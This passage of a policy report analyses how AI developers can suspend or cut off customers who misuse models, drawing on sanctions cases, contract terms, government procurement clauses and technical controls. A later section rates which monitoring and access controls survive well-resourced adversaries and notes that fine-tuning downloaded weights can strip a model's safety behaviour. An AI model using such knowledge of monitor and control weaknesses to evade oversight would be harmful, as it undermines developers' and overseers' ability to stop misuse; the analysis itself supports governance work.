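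A developer would have a similar problem if a software company broke the developer's usage policy but hundreds of hospitals used the company's product. If one executive or department was responsible for the misuse, the developer could demand their removal from the project as a condition of keeping the hospitals' service running.

### Huawei: exemptions for the sender's own citizens

The Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The department said Huawei had acted against US national security and foreign policy interests, and cited alleged violations of the sanctions on Iran.

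Small rural phone companies in the United States had built their networks with inexpensive Huawei equipment. Four days after the listing, the department issued a 90-day temporary general licence that let American companies support existing Huawei networks and phones and share information about security flaws. When it extended the licence that November, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that customers in some of the most remote parts of the country would otherwise lose service.

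The licence was well designed in that it gave the rural carriers more time but kept pressure on Huawei by not covering chips for new products. American chip companies could also apply for individual licences to sell to Huawei, and these did more to soften the penalty on Huawei itself.

### Nexperia: when the other side can also cut supply

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips. Many cost only a few cents, but a car contains hundreds of them. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. The government cited serious shortcomings in how Nexperia was run and a risk that important technology would leave Europe. The order was meant to keep Nexperia's chips available in an emergency.

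China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Nexperia's European side later stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese factory. Honda cut production in North America, and European car makers warned of stoppages because they couldn't approve substitute chips quickly enough. In early November, China began granting exemptions for civilian uses.

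Karremans suspended the order on 19 November but didn't revoke it. He called the suspension a gesture of goodwill after constructive talks with the Chinese authorities. The order had never cut off anyone's supply, so the case is an imperfect match for an AI developer cutting off a customer's access. But it shows what can happen when a government acts against a company whose owner's country controls a production step that the government's own industry can't replace.

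Some AI developers are in a similar position. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and sell access to Claude. If Anthropic found one of them misusing Claude, it would have to consider how that company might respond as a supplier.

### When deadlines keep moving

General licences and timed wind-downs let a government keep a penalty in force while sparing people who did nothing wrong. The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included no such measure, which is partly why it disrupted so many users at once. But both long-running licences stayed in force past their original deadlines.

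| Licence | First deadline | Later deadlines | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing business with Rusal | 5 June 2018 | 23 October, 12 November and 12 December 2018; 7, 21 and 28 January 2019 | The Treasury lifted the sanctions |
| Support for existing Huawei equipment | 19 August 2019 | 18 November 2019; 16 February, 1 April, 15 May and 13 August 2020 | The licence expired, except for some security research |

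Each extension makes the next deadline less believable. Suppose a rural carrier would spend $2 million to replace its equipment, and would lose $10 million if it missed a deadline that the government enforced. Preparing is worthwhile only if the carrier thinks the chance of enforcement is above 20%. After the government has moved the date four times, the carrier might reasonably put the chance lower. If every carrier reasons this way, none will be ready, and the government will have to extend the deadline again.

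A deadline is also hard to enforce if people can't afford to meet it. Congress first provided money to replace the Huawei equipment in December 2020, four months after the licence had expired. It provided $1.9 billion, but regulators later put the cost at about $5 billion. American networks kept running in the meantime because the expiry restricted outside support for the equipment and didn't require carriers to switch it off.

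The extensions for Rusal did less harm to the government's credibility, because the Treasury was negotiating with the company and could have let the licence lapse if the talks had failed. The later extensions lasted only a few weeks each. An AI developer could likewise give a hospital group another month of access only after the group had moved its first department to another model. Any extension should also exclude the misuse, as the Huawei licence excluded new products.

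### How far a developer resembles a government

A government can punish people who help a target get around its sanctions. The French bank BNP Paribas had to pay the United States $8.9 billion for processing payments for sanctioned countries. *Extraterritorial trade sanctions* (Janeba, 2023) describes how European companies gave up business with Iran when the United States made them choose between the Iranian and American markets. If a suspended customer gets Claude through a reseller, Anthropic can cut off the reseller or sue it, but it can't fine or prosecute anyone.

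*When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014) uses a game-theory model to argue that governments often have reasons not to enforce sanctions against their own companies. An AI developer has a similar conflict of interest when deciding whether to cut off a cloud reseller that brings in a large share of its sales.

Governments can also absorb losses that might ruin a company. The cost of a trade ban is spread across many exporters, and the government doesn't go bankrupt if a few of them fail. A young AI developer that loses its largest customer may have to cut research or raise money on worse terms, and its investors can replace the managers who made the decision. The low costs to sanctioning countries in the sanctions data are therefore a reason to expect developers to back down more often than governments do.

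Competition also weakens a threat to cut supply. After Western countries stopped buying most Russian oil, China and India increased their share of Russia's crude exports from 26% in 2021 to about 75% in early 2023, according to figures that Felbermayr and colleagues cite. If Anthropic suspended a bank, OpenAI or Google could offer to take over the work, perhaps within days if the bank already used one of their models. Countries that trade with a sanctioned state may risk American penalties, but the rival developer would gain revenue without a similar risk.

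Sanctions succeed more often when several governments act together. Among cases with a known outcome, Morgan and colleagues found that targets gave in at least partly in 51% of cases where several governments acted and 31% where one did. Part of the gap may arise because governments join forces when they expect to succeed. AI developers could similarly tell each other which customers they have suspended for serious misuse. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could break competition law, and one mistaken accusation could cut an innocent company off from every leading model.

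Heavy use of sanctions also encourages countries to prepare for them, as bargaining theory predicts. The Italian research institute IAI notes that aggressive American financial sanctions have prompted a slow retreat from the dollar. An AI customer can usually reduce its dependence faster than a country can leave the dollar.

A government can license exceptions to its sanctions, much as a developer can grant exceptions to its usage policy. But a developer can't waive the law or the terms of the cloud company that hosts its model. A government's general licence is also public and available to everyone who meets its terms, while a developer's exception may be a private favour to a large customer.

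A developer's sales team could trade leniency for a contract renewal, much as Trump could offer ZTE relief in return for progress in trade talks. Outsiders can see when a government has softened a penalty because sanctions leave published orders and votes in Congress, but a developer's private settlement may leave no public record.

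## What contracts say about suspension

Many large customers negotiate private contracts with AI developers, but the standard terms that other businesses accept are public. These standard terms leave a developer almost free to suspend anyone it suspects of misuse. Government contracts often remove much of that freedom.

### Standard business terms

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and the customer agreement of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to Claude. Some details in the OpenAI column may be out of date, because the next version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

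| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse that allows suspension | Breaking the law, the usage policy or other restrictions | Breaking the agreement or OpenAI's policies | Breaking the agreement, including the usage policy |
| Evidence needed | A reasonable belief that there is a breach | An actual breach | AWS's own finding of a breach |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts, not necessarily in advance | Reasonable efforts in advance, unless OpenAI has to act sooner | At the time of the suspension |
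| Scope | Some or all services | A limit or a full suspension, with a duty to keep it narrow only in a security emergency | Some or all services |
| Time to fix a material breach before termination | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days, but AWS can terminate at once if it has grounds to suspend |
| Compensation for a mistaken suspension | None, if Anthropic's belief was reasonable | Up to 12 months' fees, usually without lost profits | Up to 12 months' fees, without lost profits |
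| Disputes | 45 days of talks, then arbitration | 60 days of talks, then arbitration | Courts |

None of the three contracts provides for an internal appeal, or for a wind-down period when a customer is expelled over misuse. Anthropic can also end a standard contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so it could drop a customer it suspected of misuse without having to prove it.

The difference in evidence matters when a developer makes an honest mistake. Suppose a developer suspends an insurer because of convincing documents that turn out to be forged. Anthropic would have acted within its contract, but OpenAI might have broken its contract, which lets it suspend a customer that "violates" the rules, because the insurer hadn't violated them.

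Even then, a hospital group that pays OpenAI $2 million a year and loses $20 million in a mistaken suspension could recover at most $2 million, and much of its loss might not count towards the claim. The cap applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Under standard terms, fear of a damages claim should therefore give OpenAI only a minor reason to hesitate. It may matter more under negotiated contracts, since a customer that depends heavily on a model has good reason to ask for a higher cap.

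OpenAI's agreement also reduces what the company loses by expelling a large customer. Some customers promise to spend a minimum amount, and if OpenAI terminates the contract, the unpaid remainder is due immediately. A customer that had promised $30 million and paid $10 million would owe the other $20 million, and OpenAI could sell the freed computing capacity to someone else. This works much like the customer bond that bargaining theory suggests, and it has the same flaw, which is that OpenAI would profit from finding a breach. The customer might also refuse to pay and argue in arbitration that the charge is an unlawful penalty.

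OpenAI has broadened its right to suspend customers for breaking its rules. Under its older *Business Terms*, it could suspend a customer for policy violations only if they were "repeated or material", and it promised reasonable efforts to let the customer fix the problem first. Under the May 2025 agreement, it can suspend a customer for any violation and promises only to try to give notice.

Two less prominent terms help Anthropic enforce its policy gradually. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use Claude, so a customer that refuses one is breaking the contract even if Anthropic can't prove the original misuse. Anthropic also keeps its rights under the contract if it delays using them, so it can warn customers first and still suspend their access later.

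Customers that use a model through a cloud company may have contracts with both the cloud company and the model's developer. For example, Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's Vertex platform are an agreement directly between Anthropic and the customer. Such an agreement lets the developer enforce its own terms against a customer that pays the cloud company.

### When the customer is the US government

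The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the US government. One of its standard clauses overrides the suspension rights in a supplier's own terms. The supplier can't "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" an agency's rights to use the product unless the government contract permits it. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the agreement has to pursue a legal claim and keep supplying the service in the meantime.

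Lawyers often cite this rule by its place in GSA's acquisition regulation, GSAR 552.212-4(w). Koses (2026) moved it to paragraph (v) in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* and required the new version in new solicitations from 19 October 2026. The substance hasn't changed since GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023). A second clause, 552.232-78, applies the same rule to other kinds of purchase. GSA confirmed in the Federal Register (2018) that these provisions take precedence over a supplier's terms.

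In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that when the government buys a commercial product, the supplier's usage policy normally applies by default. Under GSA's clause, the agency still has to obey that policy, but the supplier loses the quickest way to enforce it. The supplier also can't tighten the policy during the contract in a way that changes the government's rights unless the government agrees.

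The supplier brings its legal claim under the Contract Disputes Act, first to the contracting officer, who works for the government. For claims above $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for deciding. The supplier can then appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims, but an appeal may take years. The usual remedy is money, though a developer whose model had helped an agency spy on people might have lost very little money.

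Under standard business terms, the customer loses access to the model during a dispute, while under GSA's clause the developer keeps supplying it. Which rule does less harm depends on how often developers are right. If a developer's accusations are correct 80% of the time, suspending first does less harm on average unless a day of mistaken suspension is more than four times as harmful as a day of continued misuse. A mistaken suspension would rarely be that harmful for a marketing tool but easily could be for software that schedules ambulances, so a single rule for every federal system makes little sense.

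The words "except as allowed by this contract" let a developer and an agency include a narrow right to suspend access in the government contract, for example if the agency uses the AI for surveillance of Americans. The developer would need to be an attractive supplier to get such a term.

GSA's clause doesn't cover every federal deal. The Defense Department often buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules and the Contract Disputes Act. The two sides choose their own rules on suspension, disputes and remedies. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was of this kind. A developer in a strong bargaining position could secure a right to suspend, while a weaker one could end up with fewer protections than under an ordinary contract.

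### The "any lawful" proposal

A rule about access doesn't stop a model from refusing individual requests. GSA tried to address such refusals in a new AI clause it proposed in March 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the clause would have required suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for "any lawful" purpose, and would have barred the systems from refusing tasks because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". This would have extended to civilian agencies much of what Hegseth demanded from Anthropic.

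Suppliers objected, and GSA published a very different draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it dropped both the licence and the ban on refusals. Under the new draft, the government could use a model only for the purposes in its contract. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating its contract for cause.

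GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a temporary change to its regulation, with formal rulemaking to follow (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and included further changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. GSA probably did not bring back the "any lawful" licence, because those groups had opposed it.

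The final clause may also make agencies less dependent on one model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that a supplier must provide access to the replacement model along with notice of the change, and that buyers can run their own tests. Zava recommends similar terms to private companies. An agency that regularly tests new models would have some practice if it ever had to switch to another developer's model.

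### OpenAI's Pentagon terms

OpenAI accepted the military's "all lawful purposes" standard on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract extracts it published refer to existing rules, including the Fourth Amendment, surveillance law and the department's own directive on autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March. One ruled out "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

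Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses even if the government considered them legal. OpenAI's published terms mostly forbid what the law already forbids, and the government is usually the first to interpret that law. The word "intentionally" could weaken OpenAI's terms further. If an agency asked a model to analyse a huge set of foreign messages and the results included profiles of Americans, the agency could argue that it hadn't intended to monitor them.

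A contract that repeats the law can still be useful. OpenAI probably couldn't sue the government for violating someone else's constitutional rights, but it could claim breach of contract. OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't permit more uses. Tillipman found only limited support for this in the published text, which gives a date for the weapons directive.

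OpenAI says that it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. Tillipman's main criticism is that "by the time termination is exercised, the conduct has already occurred." That is true of a single act, such as a strike on the wrong target, but less true of a surveillance programme that would otherwise run for another three years, because ending the developer's help could still protect many people. But OpenAI hasn't published how much notice it must give or how long the government has to fix a breach. If the government has 30 days, the surveillance could continue for a month after OpenAI discovers it.

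Tillipman argues that OpenAI may have more practical power through its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring it runs in its own cloud. These could block a prohibited use before it happens. OpenAI claims full discretion over them, but the contract also permits use for all lawful purposes, and it is unclear from the published extracts what happens when a filter blocks something lawful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests OpenAI may not have a contractual right to insist on it.

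### Project Nimbus: a contract with no right to suspend

Israel's Project Nimbus contract appears to restrict suspension more than any US clause does. Google and Amazon won the cloud contract, worth about $1.2 billion, in 2021. In October 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a version of the contract. It reportedly bars both companies from suspending or withdrawing an Israeli agency's access, even if the agency breaks their terms of service. A company that cut off access anyway would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Agencies can reportedly use the services for almost anything that doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or involve reselling the technology.

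Google replied that it had always been clear about the terms of service and usage policy that govern the contract, and that nothing had changed. It has also said that Nimbus isn't aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This reply doesn't necessarily contradict the leak, because a usage policy can apply to a customer that the supplier isn't allowed to suspend, as with GSA's clause.

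If the reports are accurate, the threat of suspension has no effect in this case, no matter how much an Israeli agency depends on the service. Google and Amazon could still break the contract and accept the consequences, and might do so in an extreme case. They could also decline to bid again or to sell services the contract doesn't cover.

The bidding may explain why they agreed. Microsoft also competed for Nimbus, and unnamed sources told the Guardian that its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands, though it may also have lost for other reasons. A customer with a billion dollars to spend can make suppliers compete over who will give up the most control. Four years after losing the bid, Microsoft was able to disable Unit 8200's services under its ordinary terms.

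### European rules that help customers leave

Two EU laws make customers less dependent without changing usage policies. One is the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch. A contract can't require more than two months' notice. The supplier must then help the customer move within 30 days and keep the service running in the meantime. If 30 days isn't technically feasible, the supplier can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once. From 12 January 2027, suppliers can't charge for switching.

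The Act defines these services as on-demand network access to shared, scalable computing resources. A hosted model like Claude seems to fit, although the definition doesn't mention AI. A model on the customer's own servers probably doesn't fit. The Act also exempts services built mostly for one customer from some of its switching rules, so those rules could exclude some of the specially adapted systems that are hardest to replace.

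The Data Act also leaves out assets that many AI customers would need to switch suppliers. Customers can take their own data, including their inputs and the service's outputs, but not the supplier's trade secrets. A bank could retrieve its prompts and documents but would still have to adapt them to another model.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs a documented and tested plan for leaving it, and the contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. DORA's definition of technology services covers hosted AI models, but a bank that uses Claude only to draft marketing emails wouldn't need an exit plan for it.

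A working plan reduces the harm a cutoff would do to the bank and its account holders. An untested plan would help much less, because neither the bank nor the developer would know whether it worked.

After receiving a warning, a dishonest customer might try to use these laws to avoid suspension by announcing that it was switching and insisting on full service for three months. The Data Act's duty concerns services "under the contract", so a developer should still be able to suspend a customer for misuse if the contract clearly permits it. DORA's transition period is harder to reconcile with a sudden and complete cutoff, at least for critical functions. A developer could avoid most of the conflict by blocking only the misuse and leaving the rest of the service running.

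### Better contract terms

Eight additions to a contract would make suspension easier to use fairly. Most would also cost the developer or the customer something.

Naming specific prohibited uses prevents arguments about whether a breach occurred. "Don't score policyholders using their social media posts" is much easier to enforce than "don't use Claude unethically". But a customer can get around a precise rule, perhaps by using shopping records instead. A contract could pair a short list of specific bans with a general ban on serious harm, and require stronger proof under the general ban.

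The two sides could also agree in advance on what counts as evidence. Microsoft's first review of the Israeli military found no breach, partly because the company couldn't see enough. A contract could give a mutually trusted auditor access to relevant logs and treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach. Customers with confidential data will dislike this, and some will choose a developer that demands less access.

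Graduated steps give a developer options between ignoring a breach and ending the relationship. OpenAI already uses them for individual users. It can ask a business to suspend the offending user and step in itself if the business doesn't act promptly. But each step gives a dishonest customer time to hide evidence, so the developer should be able to skip steps when someone is in immediate danger.

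Scoped suspension protects a customer's honest work and much of the developer's revenue, but the customer has to keep different kinds of work in separate accounts, which takes some engineering. OpenAI's standard agreement puts a company and its affiliates in the same workspace unless an affiliate signs its own order form. A large group could ask for a separate workspace for each sensitive department. After a suspension, the customer might move the misuse to another workspace, so the contract should treat that as a new and more serious breach.

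If the developer has to end the whole relationship, a timed wind-down protects patients, account holders and others who did nothing wrong, but it also means the developer must keep serving a customer it no longer trusts. The developer should tie any extension to the customer's progress in moving to another provider, so that the deadline stays believable.

Terms that bind intermediaries prevent a reseller from promising a service it can't guarantee. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The company can't negotiate its standard-form agreement with the AI developer. GSA's March draft would have made the company responsible for the developer's compliance. If the developer suspended the company, the company could also be in breach of its contract with the department.

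GSA's June draft instead gave developers, operators, integrators and service providers separate duties. A similar chain of contracts could require each reseller to identify its clients by account, pass on the usage policy and suspend a single client when the developer asks. The paperwork would burden small resellers. Pullin and colleagues also note that even the June draft left contractors responsible for suppliers that might not know they were serving the government.

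A fast, independent decision-maker prevents the developer from being the only judge of its own accusation. British construction law is a good model. Either side of a building contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days, and both sides must follow the decision until a court or arbitrator makes a final ruling. Anthropic's US customers may already have something faster, because the arbitration rules in its terms provide for an emergency arbitrator, usually appointed within a day. But quick decisions will sometimes be wrong, and few people understand both AI systems and contract law. A government may also refuse to let an outsider judge a classified programme.

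Finally, the customer should have a fallback that it has tested. For instance, twice a year a hospital could run its admissions for a day with a different model or on paper. This prevents a suspension from becoming an emergency and also protects the hospital from ordinary outages. The hospital would have to pay for spare capacity and staff time. A very good fallback would also make suspension a weaker punishment, but that is worth accepting for an essential service.

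Scoped suspension and a tested fallback would probably help most, because they reduce the harm that makes a developer hesitate. The other terms mostly help the developer decide correctly and defend its decision.

### A worked example

Suppose a Dutch insurer pays Anthropic €6 million a year under a contract with all eight terms. Almost all of the money is for processing claims, and €180,000 is for a fraud team with its own workspace. The contract forbids scoring policyholders using their social media posts, but a former employee sends Anthropic documents suggesting that the fraud team does this.

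| Day | What happens | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anthropic warns the insurer, names the rule and the workspace, and asks for logs within a week | Everything |
| 7 | The insurer denies the breach but won't share the logs, so Anthropic suspends the fraud workspace | All claims processing |
| 8 | The insurer takes the dispute to the adjudicator, who gets access to the logs | All claims processing |
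| 36 | The adjudicator decides | Depends on the decision |

By day 36, the suspension has cost Anthropic about €14,000 in revenue. Suspending the whole account for the same 29 days would have cost about €477,000 and stopped every honest claim. Anthropic might well have hesitated to do that, particularly with evidence from only one former employee.

If the adjudicator finds no breach, Anthropic restores the workspace the next day and pays the insurer three times the lost fees, or about €43,000. The sum is small for Anthropic, but a record of mistaken suspensions would make its next accusation less believable. If the insurer's losses were much larger than the lost fees, it might reasonably want a higher figure in the contract.

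If the adjudicator finds a breach, the insurer can get the workspace back by deleting the scores, telling the affected policyholders and accepting six months of checks. If it does all this by day 60, the fraud team will have lost almost two months of work with Claude, and customers with honest claims won't have noticed anything.

The harder case is an insurer that pretends to comply. On day 70, an auditor finds that the fraud team has moved its scoring into the claims workspace. Anthropic can no longer cut off the misuse alone by switching off one workspace, and it has good reason to distrust the insurer. It gives 90 days' notice to end the contract, which roughly matches the Data Act's two months' notice plus 30-day transition.

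During those 90 days, the insurer can use Claude only for existing types of claim. It gets no new models or extra capacity, and the auditor checks samples every week. Urgent claims, such as those from people whose homes have burned down, move to the insurer's fallback on the first day. The insurer has practised this, so it knows the fallback can handle about a third of the normal volume. The insurer has to move half of all claims by day 115 to keep the option of one extra month.

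If the auditor finds more scoring during the wind-down, Anthropic stops all access immediately. Ordinary claims would then be late, but urgent ones would still go through. Otherwise, access ends on day 160, or about a month later if the insurer has earned its extension. The insurer could then start scoring policyholders again with another developer's model, and Anthropic could not use its contract to prevent this.

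## Who can technically switch a model off

Anthropic's contract may let it suspend the Dutch insurer's fraud team, but someone must also be able to block the team's requests. Who can do that depends mostly on whose computers run the model. When a customer uses Claude on Anthropic's own service, each request carries a secret key that identifies the account. If Anthropic cancels the key, its servers reject the next request. If a customer runs the model on its own computers, the requests never reach Anthropic, so Anthropic can't block them.

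### Five ways to deliver a model

The last row of the table covers models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

| Form of deployment | Can the developer see the use? | Can it identify the end customer? | Can it stop one workload? | Can it stop the whole customer? | Can it withhold future versions? |
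|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Yes, within its privacy promises | Yes, but often not the customer's own users | Yes, if the workload has its own credential | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud reseller | Only what the cloud company passes on | Sometimes, and the cloud company knows who holds the account | Usually with the cloud company's help | Usually with the cloud company's help | Yes |
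| Integrator's product | Partly, mixed with the integrator's other clients | Only if the integrator passes on the identity | Only if the integrator separates the workload | With the integrator's help, or by cutting off all its clients | Yes |
| Air-gapped installation | No | Usually, from the contract | No | No | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | No | No | No | No | Only by keeping them from everyone |

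Withholding future versions is the only power a developer keeps in all five cases, and it works slowly. A customer that is happy with its current model might not miss the next one for a year, and any misuse could continue in the meantime.

Deployments often combine several rows. The US military used Claude inside Palantir's Maven system, an integrator's product on classified networks. Tillipman points out that the developer's agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model in such a chain, because the integrator has a separate agreement with the developer.

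The effect of a cutoff on an integrator's product depends on what the model does in it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude is an add-on to Maven. The parts that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model, and Claude seems to help coordinate them and make them easier to use. If so, Maven would still work without Claude, but it would be slower and more awkward to use. This is an outsider's reading of public information. However, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, estimated that removing Anthropic from Pentagon systems would take three months or more, partly because operators would have to check that replacement models worked as expected.

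The customer can usually switch a model off, whether or not the developer can. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. This control can help the customer's leaders stop misuse by one department, but it doesn't help when the leaders ordered the misuse.

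### What Anthropic could do about Claude Gov

The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is the best public account of a developer's powers over a model on military networks. The ordinary version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave as intended, automated safeguards detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and customers agree to a usage policy.

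Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has a much weaker second layer. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was therefore "a purely contractual limit", in Judge Lin's words.

Anthropic hands Claude Gov to the department or one of its main contractors for deployment. After that, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also can't send a small update, as a company could with ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The department and the cloud companies test the new model before anyone uses it in operations.

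These technical findings come largely from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had an interest in appearing harmless. But the government didn't contest the findings, even though it runs the systems and had strong reason to show that Anthropic could interfere with them.

If Anthropic had learned from a journalist that an agency was using Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, it could have complained, gone to court or refused to supply the next version, but the existing model would have kept running. The risk scores might have confirmed the report, but only the government's side could read them. A future contract could give the scores to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, and let that official order a suspension. The developer would still depend on the government to police itself, but the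 unit under suspicion wouldn't make the decision.

Refusals that Anthropic trains into the model work even on an air-gapped network, because they are part of the weights. But they are a crude way to enforce a policy about surveillance, because a request to summarise a thousand messages may look the same whether the senders are foreign soldiers or American protesters. If the model refuses too often, Anthropic has to train another one. The D.C. Circuit majority also counted such refusals against Anthropic.

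### OpenAI's cloud-only design

OpenAI chose a design that leaves it with more control. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military can use its models only through the cloud, and OpenAI doesn't install them on "edge" devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs the safety systems around the models, including classifiers, which are automated filters that look for prohibited uses. It can update these classifiers without training a new model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

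OpenAI claims this will let it check for itself whether the department respects its limits. It criticised other developers for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. That is a fair criticism of Claude Gov, where Anthropic set limits but had no way to see whether anyone obeyed them.

But a developer can't always tell from a request whether it is a breach. If an analyst asks a model to find everyone who phoned two numbers, a classifier may lack information about whose numbers they are or what will happen to the people on the list. Secrecy rules could also prevent a cleared researcher who notices something wrong from describing it to the executives who would have to approve a suspension.

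OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in the cloud could choose the target and send it to the weapon.

The announcement doesn't explain whether OpenAI could suspend one military unit and keep serving the others. OpenAI would need that ability to respond proportionately to a single unit's breach. The department may also press OpenAI to loosen its control. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

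### Which controls work, and against whom

Most of the technology for suspending a customer already exists. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 controls in his taxonomy have a basis in commercial systems already in use. Providers can grant or revoke access for a whole organisation, a project or a single key. They can also trace requests to an account, limit how many it sends and restrict what an AI agent may do.

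"In production" means only that a major provider offers the underlying technology. Ansari separately rated how well each control would work against different adversaries. The table counts the controls he rated adequate against a hostile organisation that deploys a model in its own service, such as an integrator.

| Resources of the hostile organisation | All 20 controls | The 7 controls that restrict or stop use |
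|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 7 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 |
| High, such as a state | 0 | 0 |

Two controls still work against a medium-sized adversary, but neither can stop anyone. One uses special hardware to prove which model is running, though none of the four providers offers it with its model service yet. The other cryptographically signs the model's reasoning and tool use so that later tampering can be detected.

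The table is probably too pessimistic about controlling customers that use a model only on the developer's servers. A large bank has money and skilled engineers, but it can't use them to make Anthropic's servers accept a cancelled key. The bank could try to get Claude through a subsidiary or a reseller, in which case the difficulty is verifying who the customer is. The ratings are much more realistic for an organisation that can run the model itself. A state that does so escapes almost every control, because the developer's filters, logs and quotas no longer apply.

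A customer who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Ansari cites research showing that this can remove a model's safety behaviour. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or a cancelled key, still work after fine-tuning unless the customer also runs the platform, and customers who download the weights usually do.

A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 controls. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Their agreement supports the count of 15 controls, but the check didn't cover the ratings against different adversaries.

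### Privacy limits on monitoring

A developer can't suspend the right workload without knowing which one is breaking the rules, and many customers pay for a service that lets the developer see as little as possible. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows how strongly customers feel about this privacy.

Before Fable 5, customers using Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, could keep their prompts within AWS. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, June 2026) reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days and let people review them. Anthropic said it needed the data to find and stop attempts to get around Fable's safeguards, and admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

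Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that regulated companies and European organisations had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from the model's developer. A hospital may have promised its patients that no outside company will read their records, and that promise would cover its AI supplier too.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in less than three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from business customers that they couldn't use the best models with sensitive information. Customers evidently had enough bargaining power to change what Anthropic could see, even though many of them depended on its models.

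AWS now does the monitoring on Bedrock. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically, and its employees may review anything flagged. Some companies are exempt from this storage until the end of 2026. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company doesn't share customers' content with the model's developer. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't answer its questions.

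This protects customers' privacy from Anthropic, but it leaves AWS with both the evidence of misuse and the most direct means of acting on it. AWS may have more to lose than Anthropic from cutting off a customer. If a bank spends $2 million a year on Claude and $50 million on AWS's other services, AWS risks losing all $52 million.

Anthropic's longer-term answer is its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers will be able to store the logs themselves, encrypt them with their own keys and choose fully automated review. Anthropic plans to offer equivalent controls to customers who buy through cloud companies. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that when a person needs to look at the data, one of the customer's own employees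 will do so.

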